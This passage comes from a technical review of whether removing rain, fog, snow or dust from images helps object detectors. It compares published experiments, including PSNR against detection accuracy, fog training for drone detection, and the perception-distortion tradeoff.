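Li and colleagues also graded the derainers in other ways, so we can check whether the grades agree. For rain with mist, they computed PSNR on 70 synthetic pairs. They also showed 11 people two versions at a time of each of 11 real pictures and asked which was better. They used a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses, to turn these choices into scores, but only the order of the scores is meaningful.

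| Version | PSNR, rain and mist | Human preference, rain and mist | YOLO-V3, driving | YOLO-V3, surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 26.84 | 0.44 | 27.84 | 23.27 |
| DDN | 32.98 | 0.90 | 26.20 | 21.80 |
| JORDER | 30.37 | 0.70 | 26.72 | 20.45 |
| DID-MDN | 28.77 | 1.40 | 24.62 | 21.50 |
| CGAN | 22.44 | 1.22 | 23.75 | 18.71 |

DDN has the highest PSNR and CGAN the lowest, below even the untouched image. People liked DID-MDN best, CGAN second and the untouched image least. Among the four derained versions, the YOLO-V3 scores roughly follow PSNR. On each set, the two rankings differ only in the order of two adjacent methods. But YOLO-V3 did best on the untouched image, which ranks fourth out of five on PSNR. In this experiment, PSNR predicted fairly well which derainer would harm YOLO-V3 least, but it did not show whether to derain at all.

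With only four derainers, a random order would agree this closely with PSNR one time in six. The grades also come from different images. The agreement depends on the detector too, since Faster R-CNN did best on the driving images with CGAN, which had the lowest PSNR.

No-reference image-quality scores were an even poorer guide to detection accuracy in the journal version. On the surveillance images, STL had the best result on all three scores (its NIQE was 3.9, against 5.0 for the next best), but almost the lowest mAP with every detector. Li and colleagues suggest that STL produces sharp edges and contrast, which improve these scores, but also blocky artefacts that interfere with detection.

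### A discrepancy over the type of rain

The two versions of the study contradict each other about which derainers Li and colleagues used on which images, and the difference could matter a good deal. According to the 2019 paper, they used derainers trained on rain and mist for the driving images, where the rain resembles drops on the lens, and derainers trained on drops for the misty surveillance images. The journal version reports the reverse pairing, in which the training data match the images, but does not mention the switch in its list of changes.

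The most likely explanation is a mistake in the 2019 text. If the text is accurate, the 2019 table partly measures how derainers perform on rain they were not designed for, and that mismatch can lower PSNR too. Only rerunning the experiment would show which description fits the published numbers.

The test was also harder on the derainers than it first appears, because the images in one of the two sets (it is unclear which) went through two restoration programs before they reached the detector. Nobody had published a derainer for rain and mist together, so Li and colleagues ran each streak remover and then a dehazing network, MSCNN.

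### Rain on American roads

Hnewa and Radha repeated the test with other images and their own trained detectors. They trained Faster R-CNN and YOLO-V3 to find vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights and traffic signs, using clear-weather images from BDD100K that contained 149,548 vehicles and 16,777 pedestrians. They picked the rainy test images by hand because some images labeled "rainy" showed dry weather. They also gave the clear and rainy test sets nearly equal numbers of each kind of object, with about 13,700 vehicles and 2,400 pedestrians in each set.

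This design avoids the mismatch that Li and colleagues suspected in Faster R-CNN, because the detectors were trained and tested on the same kind of dashboard picture. Hnewa and Radha used the derainers DDN, DeRaindrop and PReNet as their developers supplied them. PReNet removes rain in several passes. The table gives mAP and the average precision for pedestrians.

| Test images | Faster R-CNN, mAP | Faster R-CNN, pedestrians | YOLO-V3, mAP | YOLO-V3, pedestrians |
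|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 44.45 | 40.99 | 52.62 | 37.12 |
| Rain, untouched | 39.00 | 32.58 | 49.39 | 32.07 |
| Rain, after DDN | 37.78 | 28.55 | 47.94 | 29.89 |
| Rain, after DeRaindrop | 36.32 | 29.27 | 46.66 | 30.16 |
| Rain, after PReNet | 34.29 | 24.39 | 44.36 | 27.36 |

All three derainers lowered the mAP of both detectors, and they ranked in the same order for each. PReNet lowered YOLO-V3's mAP by another 5.0 points, more than the 3.2-point difference between clear weather and rain. Faster R-CNN did particularly badly on pedestrians. Its pedestrian score was 8.4 points lower in rain than in clear weather, and PReNet lowered it by another 8.2. Across three derainers, two detectors and four classes, deraining raised only one of the 24 scores, when DDN improved Faster R-CNN's result for traffic signs from 35.04 to 35.55. Hnewa and Radha attribute the losses mainly to smoothing,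 which blurred the edges of objects as the derainers removed the rain.

Hnewa and Radha also tried two ways of changing the detector's training instead of the image. One used a program called UNIT to make the clear training pictures look rainy. The other, domain adaptation, used unlabelled rainy pictures to make the detector less sensitive to the difference between clear and rainy weather, and was available only for Faster R-CNN. The gains in mAP were tiny, though Hnewa and Radha call both methods promising. UNIT added 0.07 points for Faster R-CNN and 0.09 for YOLO-V3, and domain adaptation added 0.24. The largest gain closes about 4% of the gap between rain and clear weather, and training the same detector a second time might well change its score as much.

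The mAP changes little because larger gains and losses in individual classes nearly cancel. Domain adaptation raised Faster R-CNN's score for pedestrians from 32.58 to 34.89 but lowered its score for traffic lights from 20.52 to 19.24. With UNIT, YOLO-V3 gained 2.1 points on pedestrians and lost 1.9 on traffic signs. Both methods are therefore more useful for detecting pedestrians than their mAP suggests. The experiment is strong evidence against deraining, because scores were lower on the derained images than on the untouched ones, but it is rather weak evidence for domain adaptation or UNIT.

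### Limits of both experiments

The derainers had been trained mostly on synthetic rain. Hnewa and Radha say that developers design and test derainers largely on such rain, often laid over scenes with little motion, and they think the derainers cannot handle how much this differs from rain seen from a moving car. Li and colleagues retrained their derainers, but the training pairs for streaks and the 700 pairs for rain and mist were also synthetic. The 861 pairs for drops were more realistic because they came from a physical set-up with a special lens. The results may therefore be better evidence of how derainers handle unfamiliar rain than of how well deraining works in general, although a car in 2020 would have had to use those same derainers.

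Both teams also kept the detector fixed, so neither tested whether a detector trained on derained images would adapt to them. Li and colleagues did this deliberately, because an adapted detector would no longer have been a neutral measure of the derainers. But training the detector on derained images is an obvious option for anyone building a vehicle.

The labels may have slightly lowered the scores for derained images. If a derainer reveals a car that the annotators could not see and so left without a box, the detector's correct box counts as a false alarm. This probably accounts for little of the loss, because Hnewa and Radha show objects that their detectors found in the rainy image but missed in the derained one. *Learning from Failure* (2026), which presents a program for removing several kinds of weather from images, avoids the problem by labelling clear images and copying the boxes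 to their degraded versions, but this requires matched pairs of clear and degraded images.

Average precision for pedestrians fell after deraining, so a car would probably miss more of them. Neither experiment reports recall at a fixed confidence threshold, so the published figures do not show how many more.

### Repeats with newer programs

Derainers and detectors have both improved a great deal since 2020, and current evidence supports the old result only in part. The clearest contrary case is *Global Modeling Matters* (2025), which introduces a small derainer called PW-FNet. The paper tested PW-FNet and four other recent derainers on the driving images of Li and colleagues, and all five raised the score of the detector YOLOv6. The score was 30.4 on the untouched images, 31.7 with DRSformer, 31.9 with IDT, 33.3 with FADformer, 33.7 with NeRD-Rain and 34.7 with PW-FNet. These scores average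 over people, cars and buses only, so they are not comparable with the 2019 scores, which covered five classes.

Most of the improvement was for vehicles. With PW-FNet, the score for cars rose from 35.6 to 42.1, but for people it rose only from 27.4 to 29.0. Speed is also a problem. PW-FNet took 56 milliseconds to process an image of 512 × 512 pixels, and NeRD-Rain took 419. A full frame from the driving set has about seven times as many pixels, so if the time grows in proportion, PW-FNet would need around 0.4 seconds per frame and NeRD-Rain about 3 seconds. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels more than five metres in 0.4 seconds.

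The earlier result mostly holds on the surveillance images. *Unifying Physically-Informed Weather Priors in A Single Model for Image Restoration* compared six programs that each remove several kinds of weather, including one it introduced. It tested them with Faster R-CNN on 600 COCO images with synthetic rain, and with RetinaNet on the real surveillance images. Both detectors were trained on clear images.

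| Version | mAP, synthetic rain | mAP, real surveillance images |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 34.4 | 21.7 |
| TransWeather | 38.6 | 16.7 |
| Two-Stage | 40.0 | 20.4 |
| WeatherDiff | 41.1 | 21.3 |
| WGWS-Net | 41.7 | 17.4 |
| MWFormer | 40.6 | 22.0 |
| The paper's own network | 41.8 | 22.4 |
| Clear original | 44.9 | – |

All six programs improved detection in synthetic rain, recovering between 40% and 70% of the score lost to the rain. In real rain, four of the six lowered the score, and the best raised it by 0.7 points. WGWS-Net came within 0.1 points of first place on the synthetic images but lowered the score on the real ones by 4.3 points. The two tests used different detectors, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of realism. Even so, choosing WGWS-Net based on the synthetic test would have made detection in these surveillance images considerably worse.

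Other recent tests with matched clean frames also favour deraining. *RainDancer* (2026) combines an ordinary camera with an event camera, a sensor whose pixels record changes in brightness. Its developers retrained every derainer in the comparison on the same video collection that supplied the test. RainDancer greatly improved detection over the rainy input with both YOLO-V3 and a video detector called MEGA, bringing scores close to or slightly above those on the clean frames. A derainer cannot recover more of the scene than the clean frame shows, so the scores above the clean ones are probably due to chance or a quirk of the detector. Deraining had harmed YOLO-V3's detection in 2019 and 2020, so the detector's age alone cannot explain those earlier losses. It seems to matter more that these derainers were trained on the kind of rain used in the test.

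Even where deraining helps, the benefit can be modest. *FluidRain* (2026), a video derainer that uses three neighbouring frames, recovered 25% of the detection accuracy lost to rain on KITTI, a collection of driving video, and 52% of the loss in segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. *Leveraging Scene Geometry and Depth Information for Robust Image Deraining* (2024) is unusual in directly measuring recall, the share of objects a detector finds, which is the most important measure for missed detections. Its derainer significantly raised YOLOv11's recall on 4,189 test images from a rainy version of KITTI, though the result covers only vehicles.

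Evidence from real rain is sometimes very slight. *DeLiVR* (2025) supports the practical value of its video derainer with one real rainy image, in which a detector finds one more pedestrian after deraining. One image cannot show how often a detector finds fewer pedestrians after deraining. All of these newer tests also come from teams presenting their own restoration programs, and those teams choose the detector, the images and the rival programs. Li and colleagues, like Hnewa and Radha, compared other people's derainers, so they had less reason to hope for a gain.

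Deraining can now improve detection in real rain, at least on one set of driving images with one recent detector. Whether it helps elsewhere still depends on the program and the images. *TaskGuard* (2026) builds on this by choosing whether to use the restored version of each image, based on what the restoration changed and how sensitive the detector is to such changes. It kept most of the benefit of restoring every image, which implies that restoration helped on average in its tests.

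Even if deraining improves detection over the untouched image, another method may work better. *Task-Sensitive Geometry of Representation Transfer for Object Detection under Image Degradation* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which Gupta and colleagues compared restoring images with training the detector on real or synthetic bad weather. Restoration did not necessarily give the most accurate detection.

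## Fog, snow and dust, on the road and from drones

Restoration should work better on fog than on rain, because fog weakens contrast without covering anything up. Until the fog gets very dense, most of the scene remains in the image, and a program that estimates the fog roughly correctly can restore the contrast. Detectors trained only on clear images usually score higher after dehazing, at least in simulated fog. The gain depends on the density of the fog and the dehazing program, and most of it disappears once the detector itself has been trained on foggy images.

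### Detectors that have seen only clear weather

Cheng, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Continual All-in-One Adverse Weather Removal with Knowledge Replay*, built a single network that removes haze, rain and snow. To test whether it helps detection, they ran a Faster R-CNN trained on the clear street photographs of Cityscapes on the simulated fog images of Foggy Cityscapes, before and after restoration. Restoration raised the detector's mAP over eight classes from 26.36 to 29.30 at an IoU cut-off of 0.5.

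Both runs used the same detector, scenes and labels, so the gain comes from the restoration. The dehazing network was trained on a different set of simulated haze images, which makes the test a little harder than removing the kind of fog it was trained on. But Cheng and colleagues give no score for the clear originals, so it is unclear how much of the loss from fog the restoration recovered. The gain is much smaller than the one DA-Detect made on Foggy Cityscapes by adapting the detector instead of the image. However, that larger gain did not carry over to real fog, and Cheng and colleagues did not measure detection in real fog.

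*ADAM-Dehaze* (2025) describes a program that estimates how dense the fog is, then sends the image to one of three dehazing networks, for light, moderate or heavy fog. It reports higher detection mAP on both simulated Cityscapes fog and RTTS, a collection of real hazy photographs, with the largest gains in heavy fog. Choosing the network by density also cut the average processing time. These are the developers' own results, but the gains on real haze are stronger evidence than any on simulated fog.

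### The same pipeline on a clear day

Most images from a car's camera contain no fog, so a dehazer that runs all the time must at least not degrade clear ones. Kumar and Chadha (2025), in *From Fog to Failure*, tested this with a three-step pipeline. A small, fast detector marks the regions that seem to contain objects. A dehazing network called AOD-NetX then concentrates on those regions, and a larger detector runs on the result.

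AOD-NetX is a modified version of AOD-Net, a lightweight network that combines the unknowns of the fog formula into one quantity and outputs the clear image directly. Both dehazers were trained on Foggy Cityscapes, and the YOLO detectors were pretrained. The table gives mAP in per cent.

| Pipeline | Clear images | Foggy images |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5x alone | 56.4 | 48.5 |
| AOD-Net, then YOLOv5x | 68.1 | 58.2 |
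| YOLOv5s, AOD-NetX, then YOLOv5x | 49.0 | 61.5 |
| YOLOv8x alone | 52.4 | 49.5 |
| AOD-Net, then YOLOv8x | 61.0 | 59.0 |
| YOLOv8n, AOD-NetX, then YOLOv8x | 51.5 | 61.1 |

In fog, the three-step pipeline added 13.0 points to YOLOv5x and 11.7 to YOLOv8x. On clear images it took away 7.5 and 0.9. (The paper highlights a gain of 25.68% for the YOLOv5x version, but that figure compares the pipeline's score in fog with its own score on clear images, so it does not measure the benefit of dehazing.)

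Whether the pipeline is worth using depends on how often it is foggy. If it runs all the time and the two scores are weighted by how often each kind of weather occurs, it improves YOLOv5x's overall score only where more than about 36% of the images are foggy. For YOLOv8x, the threshold is 7%. Plain AOD-Net helped in both kinds of weather, so the three-step pipeline beats it only if more than 80% of the images are foggy, with either detector.

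Kumar and Chadha suggest that AOD-NetX distorts clear images because it was trained mainly on foggy ones. This cannot be the whole explanation, since AOD-Net was trained on the same dataset and raised the scores on clear images. The more likely cause is something Kumar and Chadha added, either the attention to selected regions or the small detector that selects them.

AOD-Net helped YOLOv5x more on clear images than on foggy ones, so it may be boosting contrast in a way that suits these detectors. If so, part of its gain in fog does not come from removing fog, and an ordinary contrast adjustment might work as well. Testing one alongside the dehazers would have shown whether it does.

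The paper proposes estimating haze density first and dehazing only when it exceeds some threshold. *ADAM-Dehaze* already estimates density, but uses the estimate to choose among dehazers rather than to skip dehazing.

### Filters, chains and image editors

Aryashad, Razmara and colleagues (2025), in *From Filters to VLMs*, compared a much wider range of methods and included real fog from ACDC as well as Foggy Cityscapes. They used the same YOLOv11 detector throughout and changed only the processing applied to the image beforehand.

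Aryashad and colleagues tested three hand-written filters and three neural networks. The best-known filter, the dark channel prior, assumes that nearly every small patch of a clear outdoor photograph contains a pixel that is almost black in at least one colour. If the darkest pixel in a patch is bright, the filter treats that brightness as fog and subtracts it. The other two filters, CLAHE and multi-scale retinex, adjust contrast or brightness range without modelling fog. The networks were DehazeFormer, MITNet and FocalNet. The team also chained filters and networks, with the filter first in some chains and the network first in others.

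The filters and the simple chains had mixed effects on detection. The filters' results are unsurprising, because filters tend to amplify noise and shift colours. Chains also have problems with how the filter and network interact. A filter that runs first gives the network images unlike the foggy ones it was trained on, and a filter that runs last can undo the network's improvements by exaggerating its small errors.

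The newest methods in the comparison are general image editors such as Nano Banana and Flux, which alter a picture according to a typed instruction. Each editor was tested with a short instruction to remove the fog and a longer one to remove it while preserving the layout of the scene, the objects and their relative positions. On Foggy Cityscapes, the longer instruction consistently gave a higher mAP. The wording therefore matters, but because this result compares only edited images, it does not establish that editing beats leaving the foggy image alone.

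Editors also have trouble keeping objects in place. The images in Foggy Cityscapes measure 2048 × 1024 pixels and those in ACDC 1920 × 1080, which is larger than many editors accept. Cutting an image into tiles shifts pixels when the tiles are rejoined, and shrinking and re-enlarging it shifts coordinates. Aryashad and colleagues point out that these shifts can lower mAP even when objects are easier to see. The effect would be worst for small objects, whose IoU drops most for a given shift. A more serious worry is that editors invent content. The researchers consider them better suited to making extra training images than to reliable perception.

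To make the simulated and real tests comparable, they used only the medium-density images from Foggy Cityscapes, whose fog looks most like ACDC's. But ACDC's fog may be a poor test of dehazing, because it barely lowered the mAP of the detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested, leaving even an excellent dehazer little accuracy to recover.

### Looking down from a drone

Drones raise two separate detection problems. The first is detecting vehicles and other objects on the ground with a camera on the drone. The second is detecting a drone in the sky with a camera below it or on another aircraft.

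The main benchmark for detecting objects from drones in haze is *HazyDet* (2024), with 383,000 labelled objects in real and simulated haze. Its accompanying detector, DeCoDet, uses estimated distance to account for the haze. In published examples of its failures, DeCoDet misses objects hidden by the combination of fog and background, and raises false alarms where fog has blurred the scene. It also misses small vehicles when the drone flies high, because their finer features vanish in the fog.

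*HazyDet* has since been used to test dehazers. *Remote Sensing Image Dehazing* (2026), a review of the field, reports that their effect on detection varied widely. Two of them, SpA-GAN and LFD-Net, lowered average precision by 3 to 8 points, which the review attributes to leftover haze and unstable textures. As with rain, an engineer therefore has to test the particular dehazer with the particular detector.

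The review also reports that a detector trained on dehazed images missed fewer objects and raised fewer false alarms than one trained on clear images. Training on dehazed images takes little extra work once labelled hazy images exist, because dehazing doesn't move the objects and the same bounding boxes still apply. However, the detector adapts to one dehazer, so it may need retraining when the dehazer is updated.

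### Looking for drones in the sky

Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026) ran an unusually thorough experiment on the second problem in *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*. They varied fog density, dehazing and the detector's training in the same study, so their results show how the three interact.

The researchers added fog to clear photographs with the usual formula, $t = e^{-\beta d}$, where $t$ is the fraction of contrast left at distance $d$. They had no measured distances, so they estimated them with a network called MiDaS and rescaled the estimates so that $d$ runs from 0 to 1. They used five values of $\beta$, from 0.4 to 3.6. At the farthest point of the scene, the lightest fog leaves 67% of the contrast and the heaviest leaves 2.7%.

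The first step was to choose a dehazer by PSNR. DehazeFormer scored highest at every fog density, with 39.3 decibels in the lightest fog (a typical error of about 3 brightness levels) and 23.9 in the heaviest (about 16 levels). The dark channel prior reached only 12.6 in the lightest fog. It relies on every patch having a dark pixel, and open sky has none, so it probably treated clear sky as fog.

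The researchers then trained three sizes of YOLO11 on 5,834 drone images, holding back a tenth of them for testing. They trained each size five times, with fog in 0%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% of the training images. They tested every detector on the clear test images, five foggy versions and five restored versions.

Detectors trained only on clear images lost accuracy steeply as the fog thickened. Nearly all of the loss came from missed drones, with recall falling much faster than precision. In all three sizes, restoration recovered some of the lost mAP, mostly in moderate and heavy fog, but never brought it back to the clear-weather level.

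Detectors that had trained on fog did far better on the untouched foggy images, and restoration added little. In some cases they scored slightly higher on the foggy image than on the restored one. Pouladi and colleagues suggest that restoration can alter edges and textures so that they match neither the clear nor the foggy images a detector has learned from. Adding some fog to the training data made the biggest difference, and the exact proportion mattered much less.

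Detection did not improve in proportion to image quality. DehazeFormer's restored images were closest to the originals, as measured by PSNR, in light fog, where the detectors needed little help. It improved detection most in denser fog, where its PSNR was much lower.

A second test, on video, gives figures for the same pattern. A tracker links the boxes from successive frames into a path for each drone. The usual score is the multiple object tracking accuracy,

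$$\text{MOTA} = 1 - \frac{\text{missed objects} + \text{false alarms} + \text{identity switches}}{\text{true objects}},$$

counted over all frames. A perfect tracker scores 1, a tracker that reports nothing scores 0, and one that makes more errors than there are objects scores below 0. Pouladi and colleagues tracked drones in four videos from another collection, DUT Anti-UAV. The table shows the mean of their published scores over the four videos and the three detector sizes, for a tracker called ByteTrack.

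| Detector's training images | Light fog: untouched | Light fog: restored | Moderate fog: untouched | Moderate fog: restored | Heavy fog: untouched | Heavy fog: restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clear | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Half foggy | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| All foggy | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

For the detectors trained on clear images, restoration slightly lowered the score in light fog and more than tripled it in heavy fog. They still did worse in heavy fog than the fog-trained detectors did without restoration. For the detectors trained on a set in which half the images were foggy, restoration helped a little in moderate fog and did some harm in heavy fog.

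The means hide some extreme results. In one video, the largest clear-trained detector found nothing in heavy fog and scored 0. After restoration, its score fell to −0.578. The published scores for that video are multiples of 1/83, which suggests that it contains 83 drone positions. If so, a score that low requires at least 48 false alarms or identity switches. The detector evidently reported drones in the restored video where there were none. With so few videos, differences of a few hundredths in the table mean little.

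The test was also easy for both remedies. The restoration network was trained on the same kind of simulated fog that it later removed, and the fog-trained detectors were trained on the same five fog densities used in the test. Pouladi and colleagues say they have not established how either remedy would perform in real fog.

### What fog training costs in clear air

A detector trained on fog may hardly need restoration, but the training could make it less accurate on clear days. Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) measured this effect in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*. They trained two versions of YOLOv5m to find drones in the sky, one on clear images only and the other on an equal mix of clear and artificially foggy images. They trained each version three times and did not test any restoration.

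The table gives mAP (averaged over cut-offs from 0.50 to 0.95) and recall, both in per cent. The second column is calculated from their fog formula for a 1920 × 1080 pixel frame.

| Fog, $\beta$ | Contrast left at the centre | mAP, clear-trained | mAP, fog-trained | Recall, clear-trained | Recall, fog-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 56.7 | 51.5 | 91.9 | 89.6 |
| 0.05 | 11% | 37.3 | 49.6 | 74.5 | 86.2 |
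| 0.07 | 4.7% | 18.8 | 46.3 | 38.2 | 81.6 |
| 0.09 | 1.9% | 8.8 | 40.8 | 18.7 | 76.0 |
| 0.14 | 0.2% | 2.2 | 9.3 | 1.0 | 25.1 |

In clear air, fog training lowered mAP by 5.2 points, or about 9% of the score, but recall by only 2.3 points. At $\beta = 0.09$ it raised recall by 57 points, so if the main concern is missed drones, fog training would be a net gain even if such fog occurred just 4% of the time. In the tracking tests of Pouladi and colleagues, detectors trained on a half-foggy set had an average score of 0.81 on the clear videos, compared with 0.69 for those trained on clear images. The size of any loss in clear air evidently depends on the detector and the images, and an operator who cannot accept it could keep two detectors and switch between them as the visibility changes.

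The lightest fog that Levy Birkental and colleagues used already removes 89% of the contrast at the centre of the frame, where most of the drones are, so their conclusion that most of the accuracy disappears in light to moderate fog is misleading. Measured by contrast loss, their lightest fog falls between the third and fourth of the five densities that Pouladi's team used. Its $\beta$ of 0.05 looks much smaller, but the $\beta$ values are not comparable because the two scales use different units of distance.

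The heaviest simulated fog leaves 0.2% of the contrast. Even a black drone would differ from a white sky by only about half a brightness level out of 255, and rounding to whole numbers erases most of that difference. No detector could reliably find the drone and no program could restore it, so the collapse in detection at that density is partly a result of how the fog was simulated.

The simulation is also crude, because it makes the fog thickest at the centre and thinner towards the edges, whatever the true distances are. As a check, the researchers ran the detector trained on clear images on evenly spread fog of the same average depth. Its mAP still fell quickly, but only to 49.2 at the lightest setting and 11.4 at the heaviest.

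### Small objects

There are good reasons to expect fog to hurt small objects most. An object stands out from camera noise roughly in proportion to

$$\frac{C\,t\,\sqrt{n}}{\sigma},$$

where $C$ is its contrast with the background in clear air, $t$ the transmission, $n$ the number of pixels it covers and $\sigma$ the noise in each pixel. Random noise averages out over many pixels, so a drone 50 pixels across can lose five times as much contrast as one 10 pixels across before it becomes equally hard to pick out.

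Objects that look small in an image are often far away, so there is also more fog in front of them. In fog with $\beta = 0.02$ per metre, a car that moves from 50 to 100 metres away loses half its width in the image, while the transmission $t$ drops from 0.37 to 0.14. Together, these changes cut the contrast-to-noise ratio over the whole car to 18% of what it was. Dehazing cannot restore this ratio because dividing by $t$ magnifies the contrast and the noise equally, although a detector may still work better on the brighter picture.

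Restoration can itself make small objects harder to detect. Pouladi and colleagues think its errors cluster in particular places, as halos or distorted edges, and a halo a few pixels wide can cover a whole distant drone, though it would barely touch the outline of a bus.

Levy Birkental and colleagues predicted that fog would reduce detection accuracy disproportionately for drones under 50 pixels, but they report that their results do not support this. From clear air to the heaviest fog, the mAP of the detector trained on clear images fell by 96.0% for small drones and 97.5% for large ones (at least 90 pixels).

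But at that density the detector had failed on drones of every size, so the comparison can hardly show a difference. In the paper's own results for the lightest fog, however, the detector trained on clear images lost 52% of its mAP on small drones, 36% on medium ones and 24% on large ones. The detector trained on foggy images also lost more on small drones than on large ones at every density, with losses of 87% and 77% in the heaviest fog. These figures favour the original prediction, even though the artificial fog did not get thicker with distance and so left out one of the main reasons to expect it.

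Levy Birkental and colleagues give image size as another reason the question is unresolved. The detector ran on frames reduced from 1920 pixels wide to 640, which shrank a 30-pixel drone to 10 pixels. Running the same detector on larger frames did not help. In clear air, recall for small drones fell from 94.7% to 91.7%, probably because the detector had been trained only on the reduced size. A fair test would require training it on the larger frames as well.

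### Snow and dust

None of the fog experiments above ran a detector on images after a program had removed snow or dust. Cheng and colleagues came closest with a network that restored simulated snow to a PSNR of 32.54 decibels, higher than its 31.03 for haze, but they tested detection only in fog. In the experiments on rain, PSNR was a poor guide to whether deraining would help, and there is no reason to trust it more for snow.

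Their work does show a risk in building one restorer for several kinds of weather. The network was trained to remove haze first, then rain, then snow. With ordinary training, it became much worse at removing haze as it learned the other two. Its PSNR on hazy images fell to 16.24, compared with 31.44 for a network trained on haze alone. To prevent this, the researchers stored 500 of the earlier images and penalised the network when its output on them changed. A manufacturer that extended a fog remover to handle snow without such a precaution could make it much worse at removing fog. Even with the precaution, in real scenes that combined rain, haze and snow, the network removed the rain and snow but left some of the haze.

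The WeatherBench and DesnowNet studies did not run an object detector on desnowed images either. If an opaque flake covers a distant pedestrian, a single-image program will probably fill the spot with road or wall. A video program has a better chance of recovering the pedestrian, because the flake will have moved by the next frame.

If dust is treated, for simplicity, as coloured fog, the formulas show how an ordinary dehazer could make the colour cast worse. Suppose a grey wall with a brightness of 0.5 in red, green and blue stands behind a dusty veil with $t = 0.5$ and a colour of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The camera then records 0.65, 0.55 and 0.45. A dehazer set for a grey veil of 0.6 would turn this into 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, doubling the difference between red and blue and making the wall more orange than it was in the dust. The calculation does not show whether a detector trained on clear images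 would cope with that.

The test would be simple to run on DAWN's labelled images of real snow and sand. There are enough of them to show a large gain or loss for cars, but not for pedestrians.

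## Image quality for people and usefulness to a detector

Step 3 of the argument for cleaning is that a detector does better the closer an image is to the clear one. PSNR did not reliably predict detection performance in the rain and fog experiments, but the problem could be PSNR rather than the idea. A restored image can be "good" because it is close to the clear original, because it looks natural, or because a detector finds the objects in it. PSNR and SSIM measure closeness, NIQE estimates how natural the image looks, and only running a detector measures usefulness directly.

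### An erased pedestrian

Take again the 1920 × 1080 frame that is perfect except for one painted-over pedestrian, 20 pixels wide and 40 high. This time the pedestrian is fainter, so the error at each of those 800 pixels is only 50 brightness levels. Then

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{800 \times 50^2}{1920 \times 1080} \approx 0.96, \qquad \text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{0.96} \approx 48 \text{ dB}.$$

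An image in which every pixel is wrong by about one level has the same PSNR, and nobody could tell it from the original.

Suppose another program leaves noise with a typical error of 10 levels across the whole image. The MSE is 100 and the PSNR about 28 dB, but the pedestrian is still there. He differs from the road by five times the noise in a single pixel, and by about 140 times the noise when it is averaged over all 800 of his pixels. Yet the image without him has a PSNR 20 dB higher. The first program could erase 103 pedestrians of this size before its PSNR fell to that of the noisy image.

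SSIM ranks the two images in the same order. It usually averages over windows of 11 × 11 pixels, and fewer than 0.1% of the windows touch the pedestrian, so the score stays above 0.998. The noise would lower the score to about 0.37 in flat areas such as sky.

The image with the higher PSNR can therefore be less useful, because both scores weight all parts of the frame equally and the pedestrian covers 0.04% of it. But the example does not show how often restoration programs erase people, or that a given detector would find the pedestrian in the noisy image. A detector trained on clear images may perform poorly on noise that was not in its training data. PSNR could still be a fair guide on average if a program's errors are usually spread evenly over the frame.

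### Closeness and natural look

Closeness and natural look can also conflict with each other, as Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved. They write $X$ for the original image, $Y$ for the degraded one and $\hat X$ for the restored one, and define two quantities, both better when lower:

$$\text{distortion} = \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X, \hat X)], \qquad \text{perceptual index} = d(p_X, p_{\hat X}).$$

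$\Delta$ is any measure of the difference between a restored image and its original, such as the squared error, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many images. The perceptual index $d$ compares the distribution of restored images, $p_{\hat X}$, with the distribution of natural ones, $p_X$, without comparing each restored image to its original. If $d$ is the total variation distance, an ideal observer tells real images from restored ones with probability $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}d$, so at $d = 0$ the observer can only guess.

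A small example shows why the two conflict. Suppose the fog is so thick that a patch of the image fits a pedestrian and an empty road equally well. In clear air, the patch would have a brightness of 50 if it were a dark coat and 100 if it were road. To minimise the squared error, a program has to return the average, 75, which is always wrong by 25, giving an MSE of 625. But the result is a grey blend of coat and road that does not occur in clear photographs. Blau and Michaeli describe the general case, in which the estimate with the lowest MSE is a weighted average of all the clear images that could have produced the degraded one. This averaging is why such restorations look blurry.

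The program could instead pick one of the two answers at random. Its patches would then be 50 half the time and 100 half the time, as in clear images, so they would look perfectly natural. However, half of them would be wrong by 50 levels, making the MSE 1,250, twice the minimum. Blau and Michaeli prove that perfectly natural-looking output never requires more than twice the minimum MSE, which is equivalent to a 3 dB drop in PSNR.

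Between these extremes lies a curve. For squared error, *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) derives its exact form:

$$D(P) = D^* + \big(\max\{P^* - P,\, 0\}\big)^2.$$

$D(P)$ is the lowest MSE at a perceptual index of $P$, $D^*$ is the lowest MSE at any index, and $P^*$ is the perceptual index of the program that achieves $D^*$. The index here is the Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how far the brightness values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For the foggy patch, $D^*$ is 625 and $P^*$ is 25. Halving the index raises the MSE to 781, an increase of 1 dB, and lowering it to zero, where the output looks perfectly natural, adds another 2 dB. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) restates the formula and lists several ways to set a restoration program to a chosen point on the curve.

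Blau and Michaeli's general theorem concerns the best perceptual index available at each level of distortion,

$$P(D) = \min_{p_{\hat X|Y}} d(p_X, p_{\hat X}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X, \hat X)] \le D.$$

The minimum is over every possible restoration program. For any measure of distortion, $P(D)$ never rises as the permitted distortion $D$ grows. It is also convex if $d$ is convex in its second argument, so reducing distortion by a given amount sacrifices the most naturalness when distortion is already low.

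$P(D)$ never rises because a looser distortion limit only adds programs to choose from. This theorem alone does not establish a conflict between low distortion and a natural look, since a curve that was zero throughout would satisfy it too. Two further results show that when the degradation has destroyed information, no distortion measure, when minimised, reliably gives perfectly natural-looking images, though this can still happen in a particular case. There is no conflict if the program can recover the original exactly, for example by subtracting rain streaks that it knows exactly.

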